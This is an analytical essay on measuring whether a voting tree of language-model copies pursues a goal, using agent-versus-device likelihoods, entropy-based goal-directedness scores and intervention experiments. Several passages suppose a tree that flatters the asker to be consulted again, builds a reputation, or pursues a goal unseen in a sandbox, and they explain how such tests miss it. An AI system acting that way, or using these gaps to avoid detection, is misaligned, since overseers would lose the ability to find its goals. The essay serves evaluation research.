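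A result that favours an agent over a device therefore doesn't show that the agent description is better than a description of the tree's members. The 0.766 was a share of the probability divided between only two candidates, so it doesn't measure how a third would compare. In principle, the member-level description could also count as a device, since it turns questions into probabilities for answers without giving the tree a goal, and a list of every computable device would include it. In practice, testers use short lists of simple rules that are unlikely to include a tree of copies, so it is better to list the member-level description as a separate candidate.

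The comparison so far favours the member-level description, because the tester already knew the copies' lean from the earlier questioning. If the tester also knew that the agent's error rate was 2.85 percent, the agent description would have a likelihood of 0.749 too. A fairer comparison treats both the lean and the error rate as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The member-level description then has a likelihood of about 0.42, still well above the agent description's 1/11.

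The member-level description leads because five rounds of voting turn most leans into near-certainty. Any lean above 60 percent makes the root recommend the reversible option more than 97 percent of the time, so perfect records are common under this description, but not under the agent description, whose error rate is evenly spread. The next table shows that this lead is fragile. Its right-hand column gives the likelihoods if the tree had recommended the permanent option on one of the ten questions, which happens about 22 percent of the time.

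| Description | Reversible option ten times | Reversible option nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Device that can use reversibility | 0.028 | 0.0056 |
| One agent, error rate unknown | 0.091 | 0.0091 |
| Members, lean unknown | 0.42 | 0.0028 |
| Members, lean known to be 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.022 |

With one exception, the agent description is about three times as probable as the member-level description with an unknown lean. The member-level description stays ahead only if the tester already knows the lean. The tree's structure is the same in both columns, so a lead that depends on what the tester knows shouldn't persuade anyone that the tree is, or isn't, an agent. Testers should question single copies first, because this takes little effort and makes the member-level description precise.

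The members' lead also depends on the copies making their mistakes independently. If all 243 always agreed, the likelihood of a perfect record would be 0.006, far below the agent's 0.091. If they all agreed on a random half of the questions and answered independently on the rest, it would be 0.090, almost the same as the agent's. A tester who wrongly assumed independence could therefore give the members a lead that the evidence doesn't support.

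### Short to write down, slow to run

All of these comparisons started from equal odds. When one description is much simpler than the other, it is natural to favour it, but simplicity can be measured in two ways, and these can give different results for a tree of copies.

A *length prior*, such as the weight of 2^−ℓ for ℓ bits, ignores running time. A *speed prior* also penalises slow descriptions. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one in which a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps has a weight of

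2^−ℓ / t.

Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Outputs that no program can produce within t steps provably share at most 1/t of the total weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior gives a program of length ℓ and running time t a weight of roughly 2^−2ℓ / t, so it penalises length more heavily.

A description of the tree specifies the copy only once, so going from five levels to ten adds hardly any bits, even though the number of copies at the bottom rises from 243 to 59,049. Under a length prior, the deeper tree is therefore almost as credible as the shallower one. Under a speed prior, each extra level adds a penalty of about 1.6 bits because it triples the running time.

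Suppose, with invented figures, that the member-level description is five bits shorter than the agent-level one, and that predicting an answer from the goal takes as long as running one copy. Under the length prior, the members start out 32 times as credible as the agent. The speed prior divides that ratio by 243, so the agent starts out about 7.6 times as credible as the members. The ten perfect answers favour members with a known lean by about 8 to 1. The final odds are about 260 to 1 for the members under the length prior and roughly even under the speed prior.

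The penalty of 243 is an upper estimate, because a simulator that stops asking once two of three copies agree would need only about 74 copies per question on average. The example tree can be predicted without running any copies, since applying the voting formula five times gives the root's probability directly. Slowness matters when the members are models whose answers to a new question nobody can predict without running them. In that case an agent-level description may not be short either, because an observer has to understand the question to predict which option keeps the city's choices open, and may need a language model to do so.

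Orseau and colleagues point out that their agents are not penalised for the computation they use to plan. If devices are penalised for their running time, everything may then start to look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest weighting a goal of ℓ bits by 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, which lowers the prior weight of a ten-bit goal from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. This correction is rough because it penalises complicated goals, whereas the uncounted computation is greatest for goals that are hard to plan for. In a test of a tree, it would be more consistent to time both calculations and penalise each for the time it takes.

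The length prior over all programs can't be computed, and Filan and colleagues show that theirs can't be computed in polynomial time. A tester could still use both formulas to weight a short list of descriptions. If the top description changes with the prior, the answer depends on whether the tester values shortness or speed more.

### Two objections

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to judging agency by how well a goal compresses behaviour. One concerns systems with very few possible behaviours. If a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, the description of its behaviour is already so short that a goal can't shorten it.

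The example tree confirms this. A device whose input includes which option is reversible has only four rules without randomness: name the first option, the second, the reversible one or the permanent one. Specifying one of them takes two bits, so a goal could shorten the description very little. The agent beat this device by 36 to 11 only because the device had a separate unknown error rate for each position of the reversible option. If the device instead has the rule "name the reversible option" with one unknown error rate, its likelihood is 1/11, the same as the agent's. The posterior is then exactly one half, which makes the tree a borderline case like the thermostat.

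Offering more options would count against some mechanical descriptions but not others. Suppose each question listed ten options, with the single reversible one in a different position every time. A device that had to learn a separate response for each position would have a likelihood of one in ten billion, while the agent's would still be 1/11. But a device with the rule "name the reversible option" would match the agent again. A better test would be a task, like Go, in which the goal is short but every adequate rule is long. Having the tree plan a whole bus network might be such a task, since no short rule would produce a good plan.

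The other objection is that the test uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it can classify an accident as purposeful, as with the rock that blocks a pipe. Suppose the copies in a tree tend to choose whichever option has the shorter description, and in all ten questions that happened to be the reversible one. The root would give the same ten answers, and the agent description would still get a posterior of 0.996 against the device that can't use reversibility.

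More varied questions would expose this particular accident. If the asker described the reversible option at greater length in half of them, the tree would start recommending the permanent one. But the tester has to think of the habit before testing for it, and a tree could have many.

The test can also miss a goal that the tree has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that consistent failure may come from limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. Suppose a tree was trying to keep the city's options open, but its copies wrongly believed that leases are permanent, and five of the ten questions were about leases. It would get those five wrong, and the likelihood under the agent description would fall to 1/2772. The test treats errors as random slips, so a consistent misunderstanding looks like the absence of a goal. A tester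 can guard against this by first asking the copies which options are reversible.

If a habit produced the best answer to every possible question, a tester could not distinguish it from a goal using the answers alone. The tester would have to change what the answers lead to and see whether the tree adapts.

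## Measuring how well a goal predicts the tree's answers

Comparing an agent with a device gives a probability that a system is an agent, but doesn't measure how strongly a goal shapes its behaviour. Given enough answers, a tree that favours reversible options 97 percent of the time and a copy that does so 60 percent of the time could both be judged near-certain agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score for this strength, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. A system scores highly for a goal if we can predict its behaviour much better than chance by assuming that it pursues the goal.

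Such a score is well suited to groups. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a termite colony, where building a mound may be a poor description of what one termite is trying to do but a very good predictor of what the colony does. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest combining measures made for individual language-model agents with their own framework for groups. The calculations for the example tree below are new.

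### How the score works

MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse as their example. Their mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right, then moves one way. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. To score it, we need to predict how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. A perfectly competent one would always move towards the cheese, but a less competent mouse might want the cheese just as much.

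They therefore consider every average level of utility that some decision rule could reach, and for each level they take the most random rule that reaches it. They measure randomness by *entropy*, which for a choice is −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible actions. Its unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. A less random rule would include assumptions that don't follow from the goal. For instance, a mouse could get the cheese 80 percent of the time by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60 percent of the time when it is on the right, but wanting cheese gives no reason for that difference.

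For a single decision, the most random rules all have the same form. In situation s, they give action d the probability

m(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the average utility that follows from d, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the rule picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts the real system best:

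score = max over β of E[ln m(d | s) − ln(1/A)].

Here A is the number of possible actions, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose the mouse's utility is 1 with the cheese and −1 without it. The best value of β is ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of moving towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats.

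MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties that a sensible score should have.

- *The scale of the utility doesn't matter.* Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged. If the tester fixed β at 1 instead, doubling the utilities would improve the average log-probability for a mouse that never misses from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse hadn't changed.
- *The score has limits.* It can't fall below 0, because β = 0 is always available and does as well as chance. It can't exceed ln A per decision, because no log-probability is above 0. A system reaches this ceiling if it always takes the only best action. If several actions are equally good, the score is lower, since success is then more likely to be an accident.
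- *A goal that the system cannot affect scores 0.* Every decision rule reaches the same average utility, and the most random of them is pure chance.

If nobody knows which goal to test, the tester can score a set of utility functions and keep the highest result. The set can be every utility function that depends on a chosen target variable. For the cheese there are effectively only three, which rank getting it higher, rank not getting it higher, or rank the two equally. Because the tester keeps only the highest score, extra goals that don't fit no longer lower the result, as they did in the test of agents against devices.

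### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without touching the cliff along the top row. On 30 percent of moves, wind pushes it one extra square up. It receives 10 points in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

For a known goal, their algorithm raises β when the real agent gets more utility than the model predicts and lowers it when the agent gets less. This finds the best β because predictive accuracy has a single peak. For an unknown goal, a small neural network assigns a utility to each square, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. It may not find the best network, so the result is only a lower bound.

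In one experiment the agent behaved optimally, and the experimenters extended the goal from one square to four. The unknown-goal figures are averages over several runs, and all scores are totals for a whole episode.

| Goal squares | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-goal score mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because the task becomes easier, more decision rules do well on it, and success is weaker evidence of trying. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the real reward does. With a single goal square, the unknown-goal score is below the known-goal score, presumably because the algorithm did not find the best network.

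In the other experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise.

| ε | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the agent becomes more random, as they should, but the gap between them is surprisingly large. With only one random action in ten, the score for the agent's real reward is less than a tenth of the unknown-goal score. This is probably because the model assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, while this agent acts randomly as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A low score for a named goal can therefore mean that the system's mistakes don't fit the model, even if the system is pursuing that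 goal most of the time.

### Scoring the example tree

In the example tree, let the utility be 1 if the city makes the reversible choice and 0 if it doesn't. If a system recommends the reversible option with probability p, whichever option comes first on the list, the best model predicts p too. The score is then

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

or ln 2 minus the entropy of p. The ceiling is ln 2 = 0.693. The next table applies this at each level, counting a member together with all the copies below it.

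| Level | Members | Score of one member | Share of ceiling | Total for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 243 | 0.020 | 3% | 4.89 |
| First vote | 81 | 0.044 | 6% | 3.60 |
| Second vote | 27 | 0.096 | 14% | 2.59 |
| Third vote | 9 | 0.197 | 28% | 1.78 |
| Fourth vote | 3 | 0.366 | 53% | 1.10 |
| Root | 1 | 0.564 | 81% | 0.56 |

Reversibility predicts the whole tree's answers far better than it predicts any bottom copy's. But the bottom copies' combined score is 4.9 nats, almost nine times the root's, because there are 243 of them. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to collect evidence. To compare levels, the tester should divide each score by its ceiling, a step that isn't part of their definition. The bottom level's score is then 3 percent of a possible 168 nats, the same percentage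 as for a single bottom copy.

If all 243 copies always agreed, the root would also score only 0.020. The score compares the goal only with chance, so a high score doesn't show that the agent-level description is better than the member-level one, which predicts the root's answers equally well.

The score also does not reflect how much influence a member has, so finding out which members matter requires a separate measure. A bottom copy's vote changes the root's recommendation on only about 1 question in 200. Yet the copy scores 0.020 for the reversibility of the city's choice, the same as for the reversibility of its own recommendation, because a larger β makes up for the smaller influence.

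A weak copy might also be trying hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including this one, mix up goal-directedness with capability. Theirs is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the system's capabilities − random performance).

The measure equals 1 for a system that makes full use of its capabilities, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and less than 0 for one that does worse. They estimate capabilities from separate subtasks. For example, they test how accurately a language model estimates the height of a block when that is its only task, then calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build when it has to measure the blocks first.

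For the example tree, the subtask would be to ask a copy which option is reversible. If the copies always know the answer, a bottom copy scores (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 and the tree scores 0.94. But if the copies are trying to name the reversible option and can identify it only 60 percent of the time, each copy scores 1. The tree still scores 0.94, because the best use of 243 such copies, a single vote among all of them, would be right about 99.9 percent of the time. The tree is then slightly less goal-directed than its copies, because voting in stages wastes some of their information. A tester should therefore check what the copies are able to do before concluding that a tree pursues something they hardly care about.

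### Choosing the target variable

The same answers can score anything from 0 to the maximum, depending on the target variable. The table compares the example tree with two simple devices. As before, the reversible option comes first on half the lists.

| System | Target: the word "first" or "second" | Target: whether the choice is reversible | Target: the word and the question together |
|---|---|---|---|
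| Always names the first option | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always names the permanent option | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Example tree | 0 | 0.564 | 0.564 |

A device that always names the first option has no tendency towards reversible choices, but it gets the maximum score for goal-directedness if the target is its own words. If the target also includes the question, the utility function can reward a different word for each question, so any deterministic rule gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. They avoid such trivial goals by leaving the system's actions out of the target. Rajcic and Søgaard would probably see this choice as more evidence that goal-directedness lies partly in the observer's framework.

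Leaving the question out can also be a mistake. Suppose the asker requests a reversible option half the time and a permanent one the other half, and the tree obeys. The tree would score 0 for reversibility, and its obedience would show up only if the target included the request.

The score also depends on how many options the tester lists for each question. If each question had ten options, only one of them reversible, and the tree still chose that one 97 percent of the time, the score would be about 2.11 nats out of a possible 2.30. That is 92 percent of the ceiling instead of 81, with the same error rate. Percentages of the ceiling can be compared between levels of one tree, but not between questions with different numbers of options.

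An agent can score highly on one goal and still tend to move towards something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid containing a useless key. The model succeeded in 98.9 percent of runs, and 97.2 percent of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A tester who recorded only the goal square would see an almost perfect agent whose few errors looked random.

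Intermediate outcomes raise a further difficulty, which MacDermott and colleagues turn into a theorem about *pseudo-terminal goals*. These are means that look like ends. If a system's actions affect a later outcome T only through an earlier outcome S, its score for S is at least as high as its score for T. The proof gives each value of S the average utility of what follows it:

U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U_T(t).

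Every decision rule then has the same average utility under both functions. Any model of a system pursuing T is therefore also a model of a system pursuing S, and adding models can't make the best prediction worse.

Suppose the asker returns with more questions after 80 percent of reversible choices and 10 percent of permanent ones (invented figures). The example tree then scores 0.564 for both the goal of being consulted again and the goal of keeping the city's options open, because with two options, adjusting β compensates for the difference in how often the asker returns.

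Adding a third option can distinguish the two goals. Suppose the choices are a one-year lease, a ten-year lease and a sale, after which the asker returns 80, 50 and 10 percent of the time. A tree that always recommended the ten-year lease would score ln 3 = 1.10 for the type of contract but only about 0.007 for the asker's return, because no preference about being consulted makes the middle option best. The tester could then reject the asker's return as the tree's goal. If the tree always recommended the one-year lease, both scores would be 1.10 and the tester would not learn which goal the tree was pursuing.

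The theorem also helps detect goals that nobody has thought of. If the tree affects the world only through the city's choice, its score for that choice is at least as high as its score for any later consequence, so the tester needn't follow events for years. This may fail if the tree can affect the world in another way. For example, it could also bring the asker back by wording its advice flatteringly, and then its score could be low for the city's choice but high for return visits.

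### Where the score misleads

A system that minimises a goal scores as highly as one that maximises it. If the copies leaned as strongly towards permanent options as they do towards reversible ones, the root would still score 0.564 for reversibility. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. The sign is essential for a tree that advises a city, because the two trees would give opposite advice.

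The score also depends on which questions the tester asks. A tree might recommend reversible options 97 percent of the time for cheap projects but choose at random for expensive ones. It would score 0.43 nats for reversibility if nine in ten questions were about cheap projects, but 0.004 if only one in ten were. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical decision rules can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations.

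In a tree, a higher member's situation includes the answers of the members below it. If the tester draws the boundary around the root alone, the root still scores 0.564, even though it only counts votes. Its apparent goal comes entirely from the lean in the reports it receives, so reports without a lean would reduce the score to 0. Testers should try such reports on any member that looks strongly goal-directed.

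Small samples inflate the score. If the tester has only a record of answers, MacDermott and colleagues replace the average over the system's behaviour with an average over the record. They describe the estimate as unbiased, which is true for a fixed model, but choosing the best β on the same answers makes the fit look better than it is. The ten perfect answers from the earlier comparison would give the tree 0.693 instead of 0.564. A root that tossed a coin would score 0.053 on average over ten questions, more than twice the true score of a bottom copy. Measuring a lean as weak as the copies' with any confidence would take hundreds of answers.

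Finally, the tester has to know what would have happened after answers that the tree didn't give. That is easy with the bus depot, because the asker always does what the root recommends. It becomes hard when advice comes in long sequences. Ten linked recommendations with two options each allow 1,024 sequences, and the consequences of each may be uncertain. MacDermott and colleagues tested only small grids and warn that larger problems may be intractable.

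### Goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition gives strange results when a system can't affect its supposed goal. They conclude that in their maze without cheese, every mouse counts as seeking cheese. By the no-influence result, however, every such mouse scores 0. They concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is correct but doesn't undermine the definition, because it means only that the goal predicts none of the behaviours better than chance.

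Their next case is a stone that wants cheese but cannot move. If the stone has one possible action, the ceiling is ln 1 = 0. If the tester gives it two actions that both leave it in place, the no-influence result again gives 0.

The black-hole case is a better challenge. The mouse can go left or right, but falls into a black hole either way. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proposition covers this case, and its wording gives them some reason to. MacDermott and colleagues state the proposition for graphs in which no path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility. A modeller could reasonably draw arrows from the mouse's choice to its route and from its route to the black hole, and the graph would then not meet that condition.

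The score is still 0. The proof uses the missing path only to show that every decision rule earns the same average utility, which is also true here. The choice of graph therefore doesn't change the score, as long as the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up. If the utility also depends on how long the fall takes, and one direction is quicker, the mouse can affect the utility and may get a positive score. This is a different goal, so a different score seems right.

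They suggest that measuring performance relative to capability, as Everitt and colleagues do, might handle such cases better, but it's not obvious that it does. When nothing the system does makes a difference, the best performance equals random performance, and the formula divides zero by zero.

The black hole has a more worrying counterpart in the example tree. Suppose the city has already decided to sell the depot and ignores the root's advice. The tree still recommends the reversible option 97 percent of the time, but its score for the city's choice is 0. If the city followed the advice on just one question in a thousand, the score would return to 0.564. The calculation uses the tree's actual influence, regardless of what its members believe. If its members wrongly believed their advice mattered, the tree could be trying as hard as ever to keep the depot, but a tester who ran it in a sandbox,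 with nobody acting on the answers, would find no sign of that goal in the city's choices.

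## Testing whether the tree adapts when the consequences of its answers change

A goal-directedness score depends on how a tree answers while its circumstances stay the same. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its decision rule if its actions affected the world differently. Under this definition, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them.

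Changing the consequences of a tree's answers could distinguish a goal from a habit when its ordinary answers can't. If leases stop being reversible and the members know it, a tree that tries to keep the city's options open should change its advice, but a tree that recommends leases out of habit should not.

### Changing one thing at a time

In the example of the mouse on the icy strip, Kenton and colleagues give each variable in the graph (the choice D, the square X and the cheese U) a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness of the ice, the one for U is the placement of the cheese, and the one for D is the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second.

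To find these arrows, an experimenter varies one mechanism and holds the others fixed. Let p be the probability that the mouse goes where it meant to, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Choosing right then gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With the original values, p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this probability is 0.70. Lowering q to 0.1 reduces it to 0.30, as before, and so does making the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25. Either change makes the mouse choose left, so the ice and the placement of the cheese both affect its rule. If the experimenter changed both together, the probability would be 0.70 again, and the mouse would keep choosing right and would appear not to have adapted.

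The result can also depend on the values of the fixed mechanisms. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, both choices succeed half the time, however slippery the ice is. So the method tries every combination of fixed values. Kenton and colleagues show that this finds every arrow, even when mechanisms affect one another in a loop.

Kenton and colleagues measure the mouse's rule once it has settled, after many rounds under the same change. Moving the mouse to another square in a single round doesn't test whether it can adapt, because it learns only from earlier rounds.

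### Telling a goal from a means

The ice and the cheese both affect the mouse's rule, but the mouse wants only the cheese. Two further experiments separate them. In each, the experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects by making whatever directly depends on it ignore it, and lets the mouse find out. An outcome is a final goal of a decision if it meets two conditions:

1. The decision rule still responds to changes in how the outcome comes about after the experimenter cuts the outcome off from its own effects. This shows that the outcome matters for its own sake.
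2. The decision rule stops responding to those changes after the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects. This shows that the rule was responding because of what the decision brings about.

The cheese meets both conditions. Nothing in the graph depends on whether the mouse gets it, so there is nothing to cut off, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond. The square fails the first condition, because if a coin toss decided whether the mouse got the cheese, neither the mouse's position nor the ice would matter.

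The method then groups decisions and goals into agents. A decision and its final goals belong to the same agent, along with anything linked to them through a chain of such pairs. The mouse's choice and the cheese make up one agent, and the square is only a means. If no mechanism responds to any other, the method finds no agents.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds exactly the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

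- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with at least one of each, and no two agents share a utility.
- Every agent learns of every change and then chooses the best rule available, given what the others do.
- An agent that has several equally good rules picks among them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decision rules respond to other mechanisms for the sake of a final goal.
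- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

The example tree violates the second assumption, because the root recommends the wrong option on 2.8 percent of questions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) sets out a related framework that allows for limited rationality, but the theorem covers only agents that choose the best rule. Under weaker conditions, the method may identify decisions that don't exist, but it still finds a real one if the goal, or a step towards it, is among the recorded variables, the goal matters enough to shape behaviour, and the system can respond to the changes.

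### Exchanging which option can be undone

The application to the example tree is new. Suppose every question is now about whether the city should lease out a building or sell it. At first, the city can end a lease early, but a sale is final. Then a new law makes leases binding for 99 years and lets the city buy back anything it sells. The tester tells all the members about the law and asks more questions.

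Three kinds of tree would have given the same answers under the old law.

- *Members follow reversibility.* Each copy leans towards whichever option the city can undo.
- *Members follow a habitual word.* Each copy leans towards the option called "lease".
- *Only the whole adapts.* The tree includes a small program, the dispatcher, with two standing prompts. One makes the copies lean towards the word "lease" and the other towards "sale". The dispatcher uses whichever prompt has recently led to more reversible choices.

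| Case | One copy recommends a lease (old law → new law) | The root recommends a lease (old law → new law) |
|---|---|---|
| Members follow reversibility | 60% → 40% | 97% → 3% |
| Members follow a habitual word | 60% → 60% | 97% → 97% |
| Only the whole adapts | 60% → 60%, if given the same prompt | 97% → 3%, once the dispatcher switches |

The last case is possible only because the dispatcher adapts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group whose parts never adapt can't be an agent in any interesting sense, provided two conditions hold. Every situation in the one-agent model must correspond to something an experimenter could do to the parts, and the model must not merge inputs that the parts can tell apart. The voting rule in the original example tree is fixed, so that tree can't adapt unless its copies do. A tester who sees a tree adapt while its members don't can look for the cause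 in the combining rule or in how questions reach the members.

Voting can also make it seem that only the whole tree adapts when the copies are adapting slightly too. If each copy's probability of recommending a lease fell from 52 to 48 percent, the root's would fall from 65 to 35 percent. A tester could usually detect the root's change with fewer than 50 questions under each law, but detecting the copies' change by questioning one copy at a time would take about 2,500 votes under each. A tester who recorded all 243 votes on each question would need only about 11 questions under each law, assuming that the copies vote independently.

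News of the law has to reach the copies at the bottom of the tree. Telling only the root would change nothing, because the root just counts votes. If each copy had a 75 percent chance of hearing the news, the root would recommend a sale 83 percent of the time instead of 97. If half of them heard, it would recommend a sale only half the time.

A single exchange is also a fairly weak test, because copies could pass it by naming whichever option the notice describes as reversible. Adapting to many changes is much stronger evidence. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that learn of each change and respond almost optimally. In nearly all standard decision problems, such an agent's responses determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, and the model is exact if the responses are always optimal. A tree that passed such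 a wide range of tests would therefore contain a causal model of the city's choices, though perhaps no single member would contain it.

### Steering or just answering

Even a tree that adapts to every change may not be trying to influence the city. Suppose the copies only want to identify correctly which option is easier to undo. They would still change their answers after the new law, because the law changes which option that is.

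The second cut-off condition detects this. The tester tells the members that the city has already made its decision, and then changes the law. Copies that were steering the city no longer have a reason to keep up with the law, but copies that report the facts do. Both trees would pass the simple exchange, but only the steering tree has the reversibility of the city's choice as a final goal. The test can mislead, because a conscientious adviser might keep giving good advice in case somebody listens.

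We can also tell the tree's members that the asker will now do the opposite of whatever the root recommends, like the contrary city council in the transit example. Only a tree that was steering the outcome should change its advice. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a person can override an agent's actions, and find that the agent's best rule generally depends on how the overriding works.

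The first cut-off condition can distinguish the goal of keeping the city's options open from the goal of being consulted again, which the goal-directedness score could not do. The tester can tell the members that the asker will return every month whatever the city chooses, and then change the law. If the tree's goal was to be consulted again, its answers should stop changing with the law. If they still change, the tree values reversibility itself or some consequence nobody has recorded.

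### Copies with a common goal

So far the tree's answer has been a single decision. To find out whether the tree is one agent or many, the tester has to give each member its own decision, which creates problems for the method.

Kenton and colleagues show the problem with an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot each make two decisions. Both want to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to learn them from the person's choices. All four decisions serve the same utility, and the method counts the person and the robot as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues believe that the method finds the right arrows between mechanisms but groups the decisions wrongly.

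In the same way, if all 243 copies want the city's choice to be reversible, the method counts them as one agent by construction, however badly they coordinate. It counts copies that each care only about their own subquestion as separate agents, so in the transit example, the copies asked about construction costs, maintenance costs and discounting would be three agents if each wanted only its own figure to be right.

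The method does almost the reverse of what someone looking for a foreign goal needs. It reports one agent when the members already share the tree's goal, but when no member has that goal, it reports many agents and leaves the goal out.

A common goal doesn't guarantee that members act as a single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Each agent receives 2 if both choose 1, receives 1 if both choose 0, and receives nothing otherwise. Once both have chosen 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 twice, so the one-agent model sometimes predicts the wrong outcome. It always predicts correctly if each agent chooses assuming that the other will make the best response.

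Copies can get stuck in the same way. If all 243 vote for the permanent option, no single copy can change the result by voting differently, even if they all want a reversible one.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a property called *sufficient recall* might help to separate agents that share a utility. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that an agent has this property if the arrows between its decision rules never form a loop. The copies would lack it if treated as one agent. Suppose the experimenter makes a member recommend the reversible option only when exactly one of two copies below it votes for that option. Neither copy sees the other's vote, so each copy's best rule depends on the other's, which creates a loop. Requiring sufficient recall would therefore stop the method from merging the copies.

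But the requirement would also treat a forgetful person as more than one agent. Fox and colleagues describe a player called Bob, who has to submit a move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game. He loses if the two moves differ, and he can't remember the first. His two decision rules also form a loop, though Bob is plainly one person. The requirement would separate the copies because they can't see each other's votes, but this lack of communication doesn't settle whether the tree behaves as one agent.

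The assumption that rules out shared utilities also rules out goals that a system can reach only through its reputation. If the asker decides whether to return by studying how the tree generally answers, the tree's decision rule affects return visits but no individual answer does. In a two-agent example with this structure, the method misses both the decision and the utility of one agent. A tree that cultivated a reputation to be consulted could go undetected in the same way.

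### Copies with a common policy

The bottom copies are all the same model, so they share one policy. The method requires an experimenter to vary one decision rule while holding the rest fixed, but retraining the model changes all 243 rules at once. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss copies, so this difficulty is an inference from their assumptions.

A tester could put a differently trained model in one position in the tree, but that member would no longer be a copy. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider two agents who run identical code and must each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Changing the policy that one agent's code produced affects only that agent, while changing what the code produces wherever it runs affects both. They call the second kind of change *logical* and note that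 no formal theory yet explains how to discover its effects by experiment. In a tree of models, a tester can retrain the shared model as a practical substitute, since this changes every copy.

Fox and colleagues provide a possible repair, which is to let one mechanism control several decisions. They use the example of an absent-minded driver who passes two motorway exits and can't tell which one is ahead. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving on past both is worth 1. The driver must use the same rule at both exits. If that rule is to drive on with probability r, the average payoff is

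4r(1 − r) + r² = 4r − 3r².

The driver's expected value is highest at r = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always driving on would give only 1. The driver makes a separate random choice at each exit, but both choices follow the same rule.

In the example tree, one mechanism would set the lean of all 243 bottom copies, and each vote would be a separate random draw. Fox and colleagues let decisions share a rule only if they have the same options and the same possible observations. The 121 members higher up see three reports instead of a question, so they need a second mechanism. If the tester treats every input as text, the whole tree could share one mechanism, which is closer to how a language model works.

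Finding the best shared rule can be difficult. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that this kind of problem is equivalent to maximising a polynomial. In the example tree, a polynomial of degree 3⁵ = 243 gives the root's probability of recommending the reversible option in terms of the copies' lean. This polynomial rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the best rule is for every copy to recommend the reversible option every time.

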